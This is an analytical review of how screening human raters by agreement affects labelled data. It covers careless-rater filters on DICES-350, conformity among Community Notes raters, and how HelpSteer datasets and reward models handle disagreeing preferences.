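CrowdTruth is a set of formulas whose designers wanted to penalise dissent less when an item is ambiguous. A rater's quality Q is the product of two agreement scores, A and B. Leaving out the terms that keep the scores between 0 and 1, they are

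A(i) = Σ s(i, j, u) · Q(j) · C(u), summed over the other raters j and the items u,

B(i) = Σ s(i, u) · C(u), summed over the items u.

Here C(u) measures how much raters agree on item u, s(i, j, u) is the cosine similarity between the answers of raters i and j, and s(i, u) is the cosine similarity between rater i's answer and the sum of everyone else's answers. On an item that 60 others call safe and 40 call unsafe, "safe" has a similarity of 60/√(60² + 40²), or 0.83, and "unsafe" has 0.55. If the others split 90 to 10, the figures are 0.99 and 0.11. Dissent lowers a rater's quality score on both items, but less on the divided one. Each rater's score depends on the others' scores, so the program recalculates all the scores until they settle.

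The third and simplest filter scores each rater by averaging their Cohen's kappa with every other rater.

For each filter, Fleisig and colleagues ranked the raters and removed the lowest scorers, first a few and then progressively more. They compared the results with those of removing raters at random.

### What the filters removed

One measure was the share of raters a filter classified correctly, keeping the genuine ones and removing the careless ones. A developer who removes nobody scores 85% on DICES-350 and 81% on the survey, because those are the shares of raters who are genuine. Removing a careless rater adds one correct decision and removing a genuine rater subtracts one, so a filter scores higher than removing nobody only if more than half of the people it removes are careless.

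On DICES-350, MACE and the kappa filter beat the baseline as long as they removed fewer than 10% of the raters. CrowdTruth soon fell below the baseline, as random removal did. On the survey, no filter beat the baseline at any cutoff, so at least half of the people removed at each cutoff were genuine respondents. Accuracy was highest when the filters removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4%. In DICES-350 that is two to five people, which leaves at least 14 of the 19 careless raters in place.

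This measure treats losing a genuine rater and keeping a careless one as equally bad, but a developer may consider one worse than the other. Fleisig and colleagues therefore also measured how filtering affected the labels. For each item, they calculated the difference between the average label after filtering and the average among genuine raters, then averaged these differences over all items. On the survey, the difference hardly changed while the filters removed fewer than 5% of respondents and grew after that. On DICES-350, CrowdTruth increased it much faster than the other two filters. Beyond about 5%, all the tested methods moved the average label away from that of the genuine raters.

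A filter can make the average less accurate even when most of the people it removes are careless. Suppose that 42 of the 104 genuine DICES raters (40%) find a reply unsafe, and that all 19 careless raters click "safe". Without a filter, 34% of the panel rates the reply unsafe. If a filter removes seven careless raters and five genuine raters who answered "unsafe", the figure falls to 37 out of 111, or 33%, which is further from the genuine raters' 40%.

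Filtering also tended to reduce the variety of answers. Fleisig and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is highest when answers are evenly spread and zero when everyone agrees. A 60/40 split has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and an 80/20 split has 0.72. Average entropy per item generally fell as the filters removed more people. It fell most steeply with CrowdTruth, even though CrowdTruth's formulas allow for ambiguous items. The standard deviation of the labels fell with all three filters on the survey, but on DICES-350 it fell only with CrowdTruth.

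### Why careless raters escape

Most careless raters in the two datasets resembled genuine ones, both in their filter scores and in how varied their answers were. A minority, most clearly in DICES-350, stood out because they varied their answers very little. But the filters give low scores to people whose answers differ from those of other raters, and a person who keeps clicking the most common answer will often agree with other raters. Genuine DICES raters answered "safe" just over 60% of the time, so someone who always clicks "safe" will match a typical genuine rater on about 60% of the conversations without reading any of them.

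Fleisig and colleagues tested this explanation with artificial careless raters. When the artificial raters answered at random, all three filters detected them well and were most accurate when they removed as many people as there were artificial raters. When the artificial raters always gave the dataset's most common answer, CrowdTruth and the kappa filter failed to detect them on both datasets. MACE identified them perfectly on DICES-350 but failed on the survey.

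MACE failed there because most of the survey questions had the same most common answer. The program treated that answer as correct, so people who clicked it every time appeared perfectly competent, while real respondents, who sometimes chose something else, appeared less competent. This match between the careless raters' habit and MACE's estimate of the truth resembles the shared errors in the agreement formula.

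The kappa filter's failure is harder to explain. A rater who always gives the same answer has a kappa of 0 with anyone whose answers vary, so they should rank near the bottom. One possible cause is that kappa is undefined when two raters both give the same single answer throughout, because the formula then divides zero by zero, and the artificial raters all answered this way. On the real DICES data, where careless raters were less uniform, the kappa filter did about as well as MACE.

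### How far these results reach

Fleisig and colleagues used only two datasets, and they acknowledge the need for others with different languages and degrees of subjectivity. The survey is also an especially hard test. Each person gave only sixteen answers, which is little to base a score on, and few developers would apply a model that assumes one true answer to questions about how workers feel about their pay. DICES-350 is closer to ordinary safety work, and two of the three filters were somewhat useful on it at low cutoffs.

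The 5% figure is not a general rule either. It depends on how many careless raters there are and how they behave. On a platform overrun by scripts that click at random, a developer could probably remove many more raters without harm.

How the researchers decided who was careless matters even more. In DICES-350, giving every conversation the same label was one of the grounds for removal, so the finding that detectable careless raters give fixed answers is partly a result of the definition. The survey avoids this problem because Huang and colleagues judged free text, but the pattern was also less visible there. Either set of judgments could contain mistakes. In-house experts rated more than 40% of the DICES conversations benign, and a quick, decisive rater who finds nearly all of them harmless could look careless. Aroyo and colleagues write that separating sincere disagreement from noise needs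 more work.

### Whose answers the majority label represents

Older evidence gives some idea of who receives low agreement scores when nobody has identified the careless raters. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) computed kappa between each rater and the majority label for eight yes/no tasks from three datasets. If majority labels represented everyone about equally well, the scores would cluster around one value, as they roughly did for recognising joy in a text. For disgust, 27 of the 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3. For sentiment (whether a text was positive), agreement was similarly low for more than 450 of 1,481 raters.

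A cutoff of 0.3 would therefore have removed about a third of the raters on either task. That many are unlikely to have been careless, given the 15% and 19% in the datasets above, but some of the low scores must be noise. The sentiment raters labelled only 40 texts each on average, so a few unlucky items could lower a person's score. Disgust is probably a rare label, for which kappa is erratic. Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that misunderstanding and sloppy work explain part of the spread.

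In the sentiment data, White raters had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority label and Black raters 0.37, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). Moderates averaged 0.42, conservatives 0.40 and liberals 0.38, but these differences were not significant, nor was the difference between men and women.

The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group (standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.27). If scores in both groups were normally distributed, a cutoff of 0.3 would remove about 32% of White raters and 40% of Black raters. Most of these removals would be unrelated to race, but the panel's racial makeup would still change. The significance test also needs some caution, because its degrees of freedom correspond to 2,390 scores, while the dataset has 1,481 raters.

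A reader can sometimes judge from the item whether a minority label is a mistake or a view. In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) took 100 posts on which raters had disagreed from each of two datasets about sexism, and had an expert decide whether the minority label could be justified. In one dataset, the expert found that it could in 69% of the posts. One of the two main causes of disagreement was compliments based on gender, such as comparing women to delicate flowers, which some people find kind and others sexist. The standard was lenient, since a careless rater can pick a defensible label by luck, and only one expert applied it. Even so, a filter that counted all these minority labels against the raters would have penalised many considered judgments.

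Pandya and colleagues also found that majority votes favour what is easy to see. In the other dataset, raters sorted sexist posts into 11 types. Five of these, including backhanded compliments and support for the mistreatment of individual women, made up 11% of the majority labels but 26% when the researchers took the least popular label for each post. Choosing the least popular label almost automatically inflates rare categories, so the 26% figure doesn't estimate their true share. But a post can fit several types, and if most raters pick the obvious insult, a rater who picks the subtler type gets a lower agreement score without having made a mistake.

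### When the most accurate raters share beliefs

Thakur, Caspersen and colleagues (2021), in *A Mixed-Method Design Approach for Empirically Based Selection of Unbiased Data Annotators*, studied what distinguishes good raters of hateful language. They recruited more than 100 Mechanical Turk workers from 26 countries to label 250 tweets about Brexit. The workers judged whether each tweet was inflammatory, whether it advocated violence, hatred, discrimination or a specific policy, whether it presented some characteristic of an "other" as a problem, and whether it used a propaganda device. An expert on Brexit supplied the reference labels. The researchers removed workers who had answered at random or always given the same answer, and compared 49 raters.

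Before labelling, the raters filled in questionnaires about racial attitudes, moral values and historical knowledge. The researchers split the group at the median score on each questionnaire and compared how well the two halves agreed with the expert. Raters who scored high on a scale of symbolic racism agreed less with the expert on every question except whether a tweet was inflammatory. Raters with more progressive moral values agreed more on all four questions. Scores on the knowledge test made no significant difference, with p-values between 0.77 and 0.98.

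Thakur and colleagues conclude that the most accurate raters share similar beliefs and that questionnaires of this kind can help developers select unbiased raters. However, they measure accuracy as agreement with one expert. They argue that this expert had an unbiased perspective because the expert knew Britain well and was not a British citizen, but a non-citizen can still have firm views on immigration.

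The findings fit two explanations. Prejudice may make people worse at the task, because a person who shares a hostile view of migrants may read a hostile tweet as plain fact. Or the expert may hold progressive values and judge tweets as other progressives do, so that the questionnaires identify people who think like the expert. The null result for knowledge fits the second explanation somewhat better, because informed raters would probably do better if agreement reflected skill. But this is weak evidence, because the test covered the history of inflammatory speech and the civil rights movement, and a person can understand a tweet about Brexit while knowing little about either.

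Labels from several experts with different politics could show whether the questionnaires select raters by skill or by belief. If raters with high racism scores did worse on tweets that all the experts labeled the same way, that would point to a lack of skill. If they did worse only on tweets the experts disagreed about, the questionnaires would be selecting by belief. The Brexit expert filled in the same questionnaires as the raters, so one could also check whether raters whose answers were closer to the expert's agreed more with the expert's labels.

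Selecting raters by their beliefs may be reasonable when they have to apply a written policy on hate speech, but it defeats the purpose if the aim is to learn how the public sees these tweets.

In DICES-350, a trust and safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five more experts checked the label. The expert label differed from the raters' majority vote on 34% of the conversations. The expert label was "unsafe" and the majority vote "safe" on 30%, and the reverse was true on 4%. A rater who always sided with the majority would match 66% of the expert labels and fail a 75% cutoff. Screening raters against the expert labels rather than the majority vote would therefore tend to favour those who see more danger.

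### Unfiltered data contain real junk

The same two datasets also give developers a reason to screen raters. About one rater in seven in DICES-350 and one in five in the survey was careless. Careless people got into the survey even though Huang and colleagues had admitted only workers with at least 97% of their past tasks approved, a somewhat looser requirement than usual. They removed 59 of the 207 responses as careless or incomplete, and they call quality filtering key to good results.

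Leaving such people in biases the results. In the example above, 19 raters who always clicked "safe" lowered the share who found a reply unsafe from 40% to 34%. In a safety evaluation, this error makes a chatbot look safer than genuine raters consider it.

Some critics of filtering say little about this downside. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, argues that statistical quality models mistake differences of opinion for errors. The survey results support this claim, but it is too broad for DICES-350, where most of the first raters that MACE and the kappa filter removed were careless.

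Careless ratings give developers a reason to filter raters, but not necessarily by agreement. Aroyo and colleagues and Huang and colleagues identified careless raters by their working speed, repeated use of a single label and nonsensical free text, without checking whether raters agreed with each other. Such filtering can still change a panel's makeup. In DICES-350, it removed 14 of the 61 men but only five of the 62 women, and none of the 22 Latine raters. With numbers this small, the imbalance could be due to chance. Aroyo and colleagues kept the labels of all 19 removed raters in the public dataset, so others can restore any of them and see what changes.

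## Do raters change their answers when access depends on agreement?

Fleisig and colleagues tested filters on finished data, so the raters could not react to them. Raters in live work can adapt to a filter, and the best public record of whether they do comes from Community Notes, the volunteer correction system on X (formerly Twitter). Its raters are unpaid and judge notes instead of AI outputs, but X publishes the ratings and the scoring code, and AI developers release little comparable material.

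### How the program scores a note

Twitter launched the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the scoring program records as 1, 0.5 and 0. If the program simply averaged these ratings, the larger political camp could decide which notes appear. It therefore fits every rating with the formula

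rating = μ + h(u) + i(n) + f(u) · g(n).

Here μ is a constant, h(u) is rater u's general tendency to call notes helpful, and i(n) is the general helpfulness of note n. The last term measures how well the note fits the rater's viewpoint. Using only the ratings, the program places each rater at a position f(u) and each note at a position g(n) on a single scale. The predicted rating goes up if the two positions have the same sign and down if the signs differ. *Community Notes by X*, an explanatory post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the scale roughly matches the political left and right, although nobody programmed it to.

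Two notes can have the same average rating and very different values of i(n). Suppose that 80 raters have a position of −0.5 and 20 have 0.5, that μ is 0.2 and that h(u) is 0 for everyone. If both groups give the first note an average of 0.7, its i(n) is 0.5. If the larger group gives the second note 0.85 and the smaller group gives it 0.10, the overall average is still 0.7. But the gap between the groups is counted as a difference in viewpoint, with g(n) = −0.75, and i(n) is only 0.275. A note becomes public once i(n) reaches 0.4, so only the first would be public. This example ignores the real program's penalty on large values in the formula.

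Notes with an i(n) below about −0.05 get the status "Not Helpful", and those between that and the "Helpful" threshold stay at "Needs More Ratings". *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) found that 9.4% of the notes written since January 2024 were rated Helpful and 87.1% still needed more ratings, which leaves 3.5% as Not Helpful.

### What raters gain by matching the outcome

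In September 2022, Twitter introduced a score called Rating Impact, which starts at zero for new contributors. It rises when a contributor rates a note before the note has a status and the rating matches the status it later receives, and it falls when the two conflict. Contributors can write notes once they reach five points. Everyone who joins can rate notes, according to a platform statement quoted by Social Media Today, so a low score doesn't stop anyone from rating.

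A second score determines whether a person's ratings count. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a page of the platform's documentation, defines it as

rater helpfulness = (s − 10h) / t,

where t is the number of eligible ratings, s is how many of them matched the note's final status, and h is how many notes the rater called helpful that a broad range of other raters tagged as harassment or abuse. The program leaves anyone below 0.66 out of a second round of scoring, which decides the status of the notes. A rater with eight matches out of 12 scores 0.67 and stays in, while one with seven scores 0.58 and drops out. A single vote for an abusive note would reduce a perfect record of 20 matches to 0.5.

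Community Notes says it uses this filter to give more influence to people who can recognise notes that others with different viewpoints will find helpful, and to make manipulation harder. To be eligible, a rating must come within 48 hours of the note's creation and, in most cases, before the note has a status, so raters can't copy a known result, though they can still try to guess it.

Notes that never reach a status don't affect either score, so a rater can disagree with everyone about an unresolved note without penalty. This makes these rules milder than an admission test that scores every item. But because only notes that reach a status can raise a score, someone who wants to write notes has a reason to spend time on easy cases, even if they would never change an answer.

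The filter may also miss careless raters, for the reason Fleisig and colleagues found in their artificial data. With the proportions above, a person who marked every note as helpful would match the status of about 73% of the notes that receive one, which is enough to pass if they don't endorse too many abusive notes.

*Community Notes by X* objects that the system makes people give their honest judgment and predict the judgment of others with the same click, though the two tasks contradict each other. The post suggests collecting the two answers separately. Its author first thought the rules encouraged raters to appear neutral, but later found the incentives less clear because the program gives extra weight to ratings that go against a rater's usual leaning.

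### A model of conforming raters

Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, describe the rater's choice mathematically. A rater has a private view r of a note and expects the outcome m, both on a scale where positive numbers mean helpful and negative numbers mean not helpful. Leaving out a random term that doesn't affect the choice, reporting a value a gives the rater a payoff of

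U(a) = −(ρ/2)(a − r)² − ((1 − ρ)/2)(a − m)².

The first term is the cost of misreporting one's own view, and the second is the expected penalty for deviating from the outcome. The weight ρ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher ρ means a more honest rater. Setting the slope of U to zero gives the best report:

a = ρr + (1 − ρ)m.

A rater might find a note mildly unhelpful (r = −0.4) but expect it to succeed (m = 0.8). If ρ = 0.7, the rater's best report is −0.04, so they still mark the note as not helpful. If ρ = 0.6, the best report is 0.08, so they mark it as helpful even though their opinion of it hasn't changed.

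The researchers assume that ρ is lower for more controversial notes. They prove that if everyone reports honestly, the program's estimates of i(n) approach the true values as the numbers of raters and notes grow. If raters conform, the estimate for at least one note settles on a wrong value, and adding more raters doesn't correct it.

Conformity also makes the minority look smaller than it is. In the model, the program's estimate of a rater's position averages

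w · f(u) + c(1 − w),

where w falls as raters conform more on polarising notes, and c reflects the pull of the expected outcome. Suppose that the majority has positive positions, w is 0.8 and c is 0.5. A rater whose true position is −0.10 then appears at 0.02, on the majority's side.

These proofs show what follows if raters conform. They are not evidence that raters do conform, because the model assumes it. The model also assumes that each person rates a random selection of notes, so it does not cover raters who avoid contested notes altogether.

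### What changed among the raters

To look for conformity in practice, Alimohammadi and colleagues analysed the public ratings from 1 June 2022 to 31 May 2023 and treated 1 October 2022 as the start of the new rules. The public data don't include raters' positions, so the researchers reconstructed them for each week by running the platform's published code from December 2022 on all ratings up to that point. The code makes the majority's positions negative, so the researchers call raters with positive positions "minority-aligned". The term refers to a position on the code's scale, not to a demographic group.

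The minority-aligned share of raters fell from 41.6% before October to 36.2% afterwards. The remaining minority-aligned raters also moved closer to the centre, from an average position of 0.522 to 0.413.

New arrivals could have produced this change without anyone changing their answers. The researchers therefore compared early users, who had been active before October, with new users, who joined between October and January. They measured how far each person's estimated position moved from the start of October to the start of January. Early users moved towards the majority by 0.049 on average, while new users hardly moved (0.003 in the other direction). Over about the same period, the share of users on the minority side fell from 31.4% to 24.8% among early users and from 50.3% to 49.5% among new users. When the researchers used code based on the platform's May 2025 version, the fall among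 early users was less than half as large, from 30.8% to 27.8%.

Another test followed 1,202 people who were active both before and after the cutoff. The rank correlation between viewpoint fit, f(u) · g(n), and their ratings was 0.792 before October and 0.525 from October to the end of the year. The researchers rarely got so large a drop when they randomly reassigned ratings to the two periods (p = 0.004).

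A lower correlation means that viewpoint predicted ratings less well, which would happen if people had begun to rate by the expected outcome. A decline in partisan notes could have the same effect. The average distance of notes from the centre fell from 0.451 to 0.408, and when viewpoint fit varies less, the correlation can drop even if every rater keeps the same standards. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the effect of viewpoint fit on ratings in a regression also fell, from 1.38 to 0.85, and less variation wouldn't by itself cause that.

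Even if raters did change their answers, their ratings could have improved. A note needs support from people who usually disagree, so a rater trying to match the outcome has a reason to set partisan loyalty aside. The correlation would fall whether a conservative stopped rejecting accurate notes on conservative posts or stopped reporting real errors in popular notes. Researchers can't tell the two apart from the ratings alone, because the ratings don't include an independent measure of accuracy.

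The researchers also report that the scoring program's predictions got worse after the cutoff, with average squared error on the following week's ratings rising from 0.093 to 0.163. They take this as a sign of strategic behaviour, but it doesn't fit their model well. Raters who conform move towards a common target, which should make them easier to predict unless their guesses about the outcome are noisier than their own opinions. An influx of people with short rating histories would make prediction harder even if none of them behaved strategically.

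### What happened on controversial topics

If raters want to match the outcome, they should prefer topics on which the outcome is easy to guess. Alimohammadi and colleagues sorted notes by topic and compared minority-aligned raters with the rest over the 12 weeks before and after the cutoff. The share of minority-aligned raters' ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to the others (p = 0.028). Their total number of ratings rose by about 14% relative to the others, though this increase was not quite statistically significant.

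Notes on controversial topics also benefited less from the other changes that autumn. The share of posts whose first note became Helpful rose from 6.1% to 12.6% for these topics, compared with 6.2% to 19.9% for other topics. The researchers estimate that the gap widened by about nine percentage points in the first 12 weeks, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 16.

These results depend partly on the method used to sort notes by topic. The main, keyword-based method gave no topic to 64% of notes, and its labels matched those of two language-model classifiers on only about 11% of the notes that both approaches had sorted. It classified the rivalry between the footballers Messi and Ronaldo as controversial and climate change as uncontroversial. With the language models' labels, the success rate of controversial notes fell instead of doubling. The widening gap between controversial and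 uncontroversial topics is the more reliable finding because it appeared under every method.

### Did the rule improve the notes?

On 21 December 2022, Twitter said its Rating Impact rule had "increased average note quality so much" that contributors admitted before September would now also have to meet it. The announcement, reproduced in BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* (2022), contains no figures and does not define quality.

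The rising share of Helpful notes is consistent with the claim, but Alimohammadi and colleagues mention that the platform relaxed its definition of helpfulness at around the same time, which would have increased the share anyway. Using a note's status as the measure is also circular. People earn the right to write by predicting which notes will become Helpful, so they should be good at writing such notes, whether or not these notes are more accurate.

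Outside experts can provide a better measure. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a study in which medical professionals found 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 accurate. This is good evidence that notes can be reliable on a technical subject, but the study doesn't compare notes from before and after the rule.

### Leaving, exclusion and changed answers

An agreement rule can reduce visible dissent in three ways. Dissenters may leave, the operator may exclude them, or they may stay and answer differently. The third is the hardest to repair because there is no record of the answers that raters withheld.

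People leaving can't explain the drop in correlation in the fixed cohort, because everyone in it remained active, but it may matter more for the system as a whole. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that only 46% of the people who wrote notes in the first half of 2023 were still writing a year later. They also compared newcomers whose first note just reached the threshold of 0.4 with those whose note just missed it, and found no clear effect on whether they wrote again. So a single unfavourable outcome may not drive people away. But these figures cover writers, and don't show whether people with minority views leave more often.

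A few departures could have a large effect, because a small minority of users gives a disproportionate share of all ratings, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026). The fall from 41.6% to 36.2% counts each rater once, so the change in the ratings that decided the notes' status may have been larger or smaller.

The 0.66 filter, which excludes low-scoring raters, is unlikely to have caused the fall directly, because Alimohammadi and colleagues reconstructed positions with a single round of scoring that includes those raters. The filter's rules also refer to dates in May 2022, which suggests that agreement already affected a rater's influence before Rating Impact existed. Excluding people from writing notes could have had an indirect effect by changing which notes others could rate.

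Evidence that raters changed their answers is hard to separate from a change in which notes they rated. Minority-aligned raters turned towards less controversial notes, which could move their estimated positions even if they would have rated each note the same as before. Isolating changed answers would require the same people's ratings of closely similar notes from both periods.

### Did Rating Impact cause the change?

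Alimohammadi and colleagues had no randomised control group, and a great deal happened in those four months:

| 2022 | Change |
|---|---|
| September | New contributors need a Rating Impact of five to write notes; Twitter starts to admit larger groups of contributors |
| Early October | Notes become visible to all users in the United States |
| Late October | Elon Musk buys Twitter |
| 21 December | The rule now also covers contributors from before September |

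Twitter announced the larger intake and wider visibility together with Rating Impact. Poynter (2022) reported that by early November Musk had endorsed the system and planned to rename it Community Notes. After the takeover, the platform opened the system to many more people. A bigger and better-known system attracts different raters and covers different posts, and either change could shift the estimates.

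One of the researchers' checks is evidence that the change of owner isn't the full explanation. For the nine weeks on each side of 1 October, they measured how clearly raters' positions formed two separate groups. The measure dropped at the cutoff (p = 0.003), almost four weeks before Musk's purchase. But the cutoff is only days from the date when notes became visible across the country, so the drop could reflect that expansion rather than Rating Impact. A sudden drop is also not what conformity would be expected to produce, because each weekly estimate uses all earlier ratings. New behaviour by established raters should show up gradually, whereas a wave of new raters could change the estimate at once. The 18 weekly values also share most of their data, and the reported standard errors don't correct for this.

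None of the other checks isolates the effect of the change of owner. About two-thirds of the 12 weeks after the cutoff fall after Musk's purchase, and the correlation in the fixed cohort declined steadily instead of dropping on one date. Comparing minority-aligned raters with the rest removes only influences that affected both groups equally, and Musk's arrival may well have affected them differently, since the scale roughly separates left from right.

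The comparison of early and new users has a more basic problem. The researchers treat early users as the people who experienced the new policy, but the announcement reproduced in BGR shows that the five-point requirement applied only to new contributors until 21 December. Early users moved even though they were exempt for all but the last 11 days of the period up to 1 January, while new users faced the requirement from their first day and didn't move. New users may have conformed from the start, but then most of them would probably have been on the majority's side, and they were split about evenly. Early users may have cared about their score anyway, or guessed that the platform would extend the rule to them, but their movement is still only weak evidence that the requirement made them conform.

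Strategic conformity is therefore still a plausible explanation of the data, but so is the system's rapid growth under a new owner. The December extension allows a cleaner test. Early contributors who had five points kept the right to write, while most of those below five lost it and had to earn it back. If access drives conformity, the ratings of those who lost the right should have moved further towards the expected outcomes after 21 December than the ratings of those who kept it. The effect should also weaken once a person reaches five points and can write.

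## How does the selection feed back into preference data and reward models?

The choice of raters for one dataset can affect who gets to work on the next, because developers reuse the labels and models that come out of the first as references. The loop has four steps:

1. A developer admits raters who match the existing reference labels.
2. These raters compare or score responses, and the developer drops ratings that stand out.
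3. A reward model learns from the remaining ratings, and a language model learns to produce responses with a high reward.
4. The developer labels new items with the raters' majority votes, the reward model or the trained language model, and tests the next raters against these labels.

Dropping careless people and ratings improves the references with each cycle, but if accurate dissenters or their ratings are dropped, each cycle starts with references that contain less of their view.

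### Which ratings HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 keep

Selection can continue after raters are admitted, when developers decide which ratings to keep. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset Nvidia built from about 10,700 prompts with two responses each. Three raters scored every response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. If their scores differed by more than two points, two more raters scored the response, and the team kept the three scores that agreed most. Scale AI, which supplied the raters, also removed the work of people who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, the team dropped prompts for which the remaining scores differed by more than two points, about 10% of the samples. Nvidia and Scale AI together excluded about half of all ratings.

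Suppose the first three raters score a response 0, 3 and 4, and the two extra raters score it 1 and 3. The five scores average 2.2, but the dataset keeps only the three closest to each other, 3, 3 and 4, which average 3.3. The result is the same whether the two low scorers were careless or had noticed a mistake that the others missed.

The last threshold can only remove responses with fewer than five usable scores, because any five scores between 0 and 4 include three that pass. The middle score is always within two points of either the lowest or the highest. If raters split evenly, with scores of 0, 0, 2, 4 and 4, the recorded average would be either 0.7 or 3.3, depending on how the program breaks the tie.

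Weighted Cohen's kappa for helpfulness, which penalises large differences more heavily, rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.706 after the team had clarified its guidelines and removed outlying ratings, and to 0.791 after the final cut. Clearer guidelines probably improved the ratings, but discarding the scores that differ most raises kappa even if every rater judges as before.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied a similar rule to about 40,000 comparisons, including programming tasks and 13 languages other than English. Three to five raters gave each pair a score from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The team again kept the closest three scores, dropped the pair if these differed by more than two points, and rounded their average. If five raters give −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2, the average is 0, but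 the three kept scores average 1.7, which rounds to 2, a clear win for the second response. The team reads a wide spread as a sign that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something important. Pairs that round to zero remain in the public dataset, but the team did not train its reward models on them.

Reward models trained on these datasets scored well. On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known better answer, a Llama 3 model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%. The same model scored 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer, which had one rater per response, and 79.1% and 73.9% when trained on two older datasets. Models trained on HelpSteer3 beat earlier reward models by about ten points on two harder benchmarks. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the filter, because the newer datasets also used different prompts and took their responses from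 stronger models. On an optional part of RewardBench made up of older preference data, the HelpSteer2 model scored 66.5%, slightly below the models trained on the other three datasets. The benchmarks also count only one response in each pair as correct, so a high score is little evidence of what happened to minority views.

### What the excluded ratings were about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, put the excluded HelpSteer2 ratings back and studied the disagreements, along with those in MultiPref, a dataset in which four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs. They counted a pair as divided if raters preferred different responses, unless everyone chose a tie or had only a slight preference. Raters were divided on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. On 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, each response had at least one rater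 who strongly preferred it.

The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs to find out why raters had disagreed. A pair could have several causes:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
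| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two refusals worded differently | 20% | 0% |

In one pair, a user had asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other 53, and two attentive people could easily choose differently. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and unclear requests. Sorting the causes took some judgement, and the three researchers who checked the categories on 50 pairs from each dataset agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.6.

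Errors in a response played a part in 14% to 24% of the divided pairs, so discarding outlying scores will also remove some real mistakes.

### How reward models score divided pairs

An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score, r. Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A to response B. If the model trains on the individual votes, its loss is lowest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.6, which means a score difference of 0.41. If the developer converts the votes into a majority label, the pair counts as a win for A, and training pushes the difference up just as it would for a unanimous pair.

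Zhang and colleagues measured the result on held-out examples, using a reward model trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores. The model's scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average when raters agreed on a winner, and by 0.86 when most of them called a tie. When some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, the difference was 1.34, closer to that for an agreed winner than to that for a tie.

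The researchers also checked whether a small gap could at least warn a developer that raters disagree. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every vote instead of the majority label made no real difference. One likely reason is that a small gap can mean either that raters find the responses about equally good or that some strongly prefer one and others strongly prefer the other.

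Using every vote instead of combined labels also lowered accuracy at predicting individual raters' choices only slightly, from 68.3% to 67.8% on HelpSteer2 and from 66.3% to 64.8% on MultiPref. Both methods used the same items, so this comparison is a fairer test of combining votes than the benchmark results above.

### Training with disagreement kept

A reward model can represent divided opinion if it predicts two numbers for each response, an average reward r and a spread s. The probability that a person prefers A is then

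P(A preferred) = Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a difference of 1 in average reward, a spread of 0.5 for both responses gives a probability of 92%, while a spread of 2 gives 64%. Zhang and colleagues trained such a model to match the distribution of raters' votes. It was as accurate as the ordinary models and better at detecting strongly divided pairs, with 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A variant that predicted the whole distribution of helpfulness scores reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. That is a clear improvement on chance but not yet a dependable warning.

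Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that preferences alone can't determine the averages or spreads in models of this kind, because doubling all of them leaves every probability unchanged. They solve this by adding two yes/no labels for each response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low and a high threshold. They report better reward models, and better language models trained with them, on four datasets that include MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The method keeps the raters' disagreement, but the extra labels come from existing reward models or from LLM judges (language models that score responses in place of people), so its measure of quality depends on those models.

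Researchers disagree on whether minority labels help or harm training. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when raters systematically disagree, the distribution of their votes is a better training target than any single label. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), which deals with image generators, treats minority labels as harmful and reduces their influence.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) reverses the usual filter. To train a reward model for a minority group, it keeps only the group's preferences that contradict a general reward model and discards the rest as generic. One half to one third of the data remains, with a reported data efficiency of 170% to 280%. This filter can also increase the share of mistaken labels. If 30 of 100 labels reflect real differences and another 10 are mistakes that also contradict the general model, the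 filter keeps these 40, and the share of mistakes rises from 10% to 25%.

### Filtering preferences with a reward model

Many developers remove labels that contradict a reward model. Suppose 100 raters compare responses A and B, and 70 prefer A. A reward model trained on their votes gives A the higher reward. If the developer then drops every label that contradicts the model, only the 70 votes for A remain, and the next reward model learns from votes that appear unanimous.

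*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared the labels in open preference datasets with a reward model's scores. In most task categories, the two disagreed on a notable share of pairs, which the paper takes as support for filtering out noisy examples. However, a disagreement doesn't show whether the label or the model is wrong.

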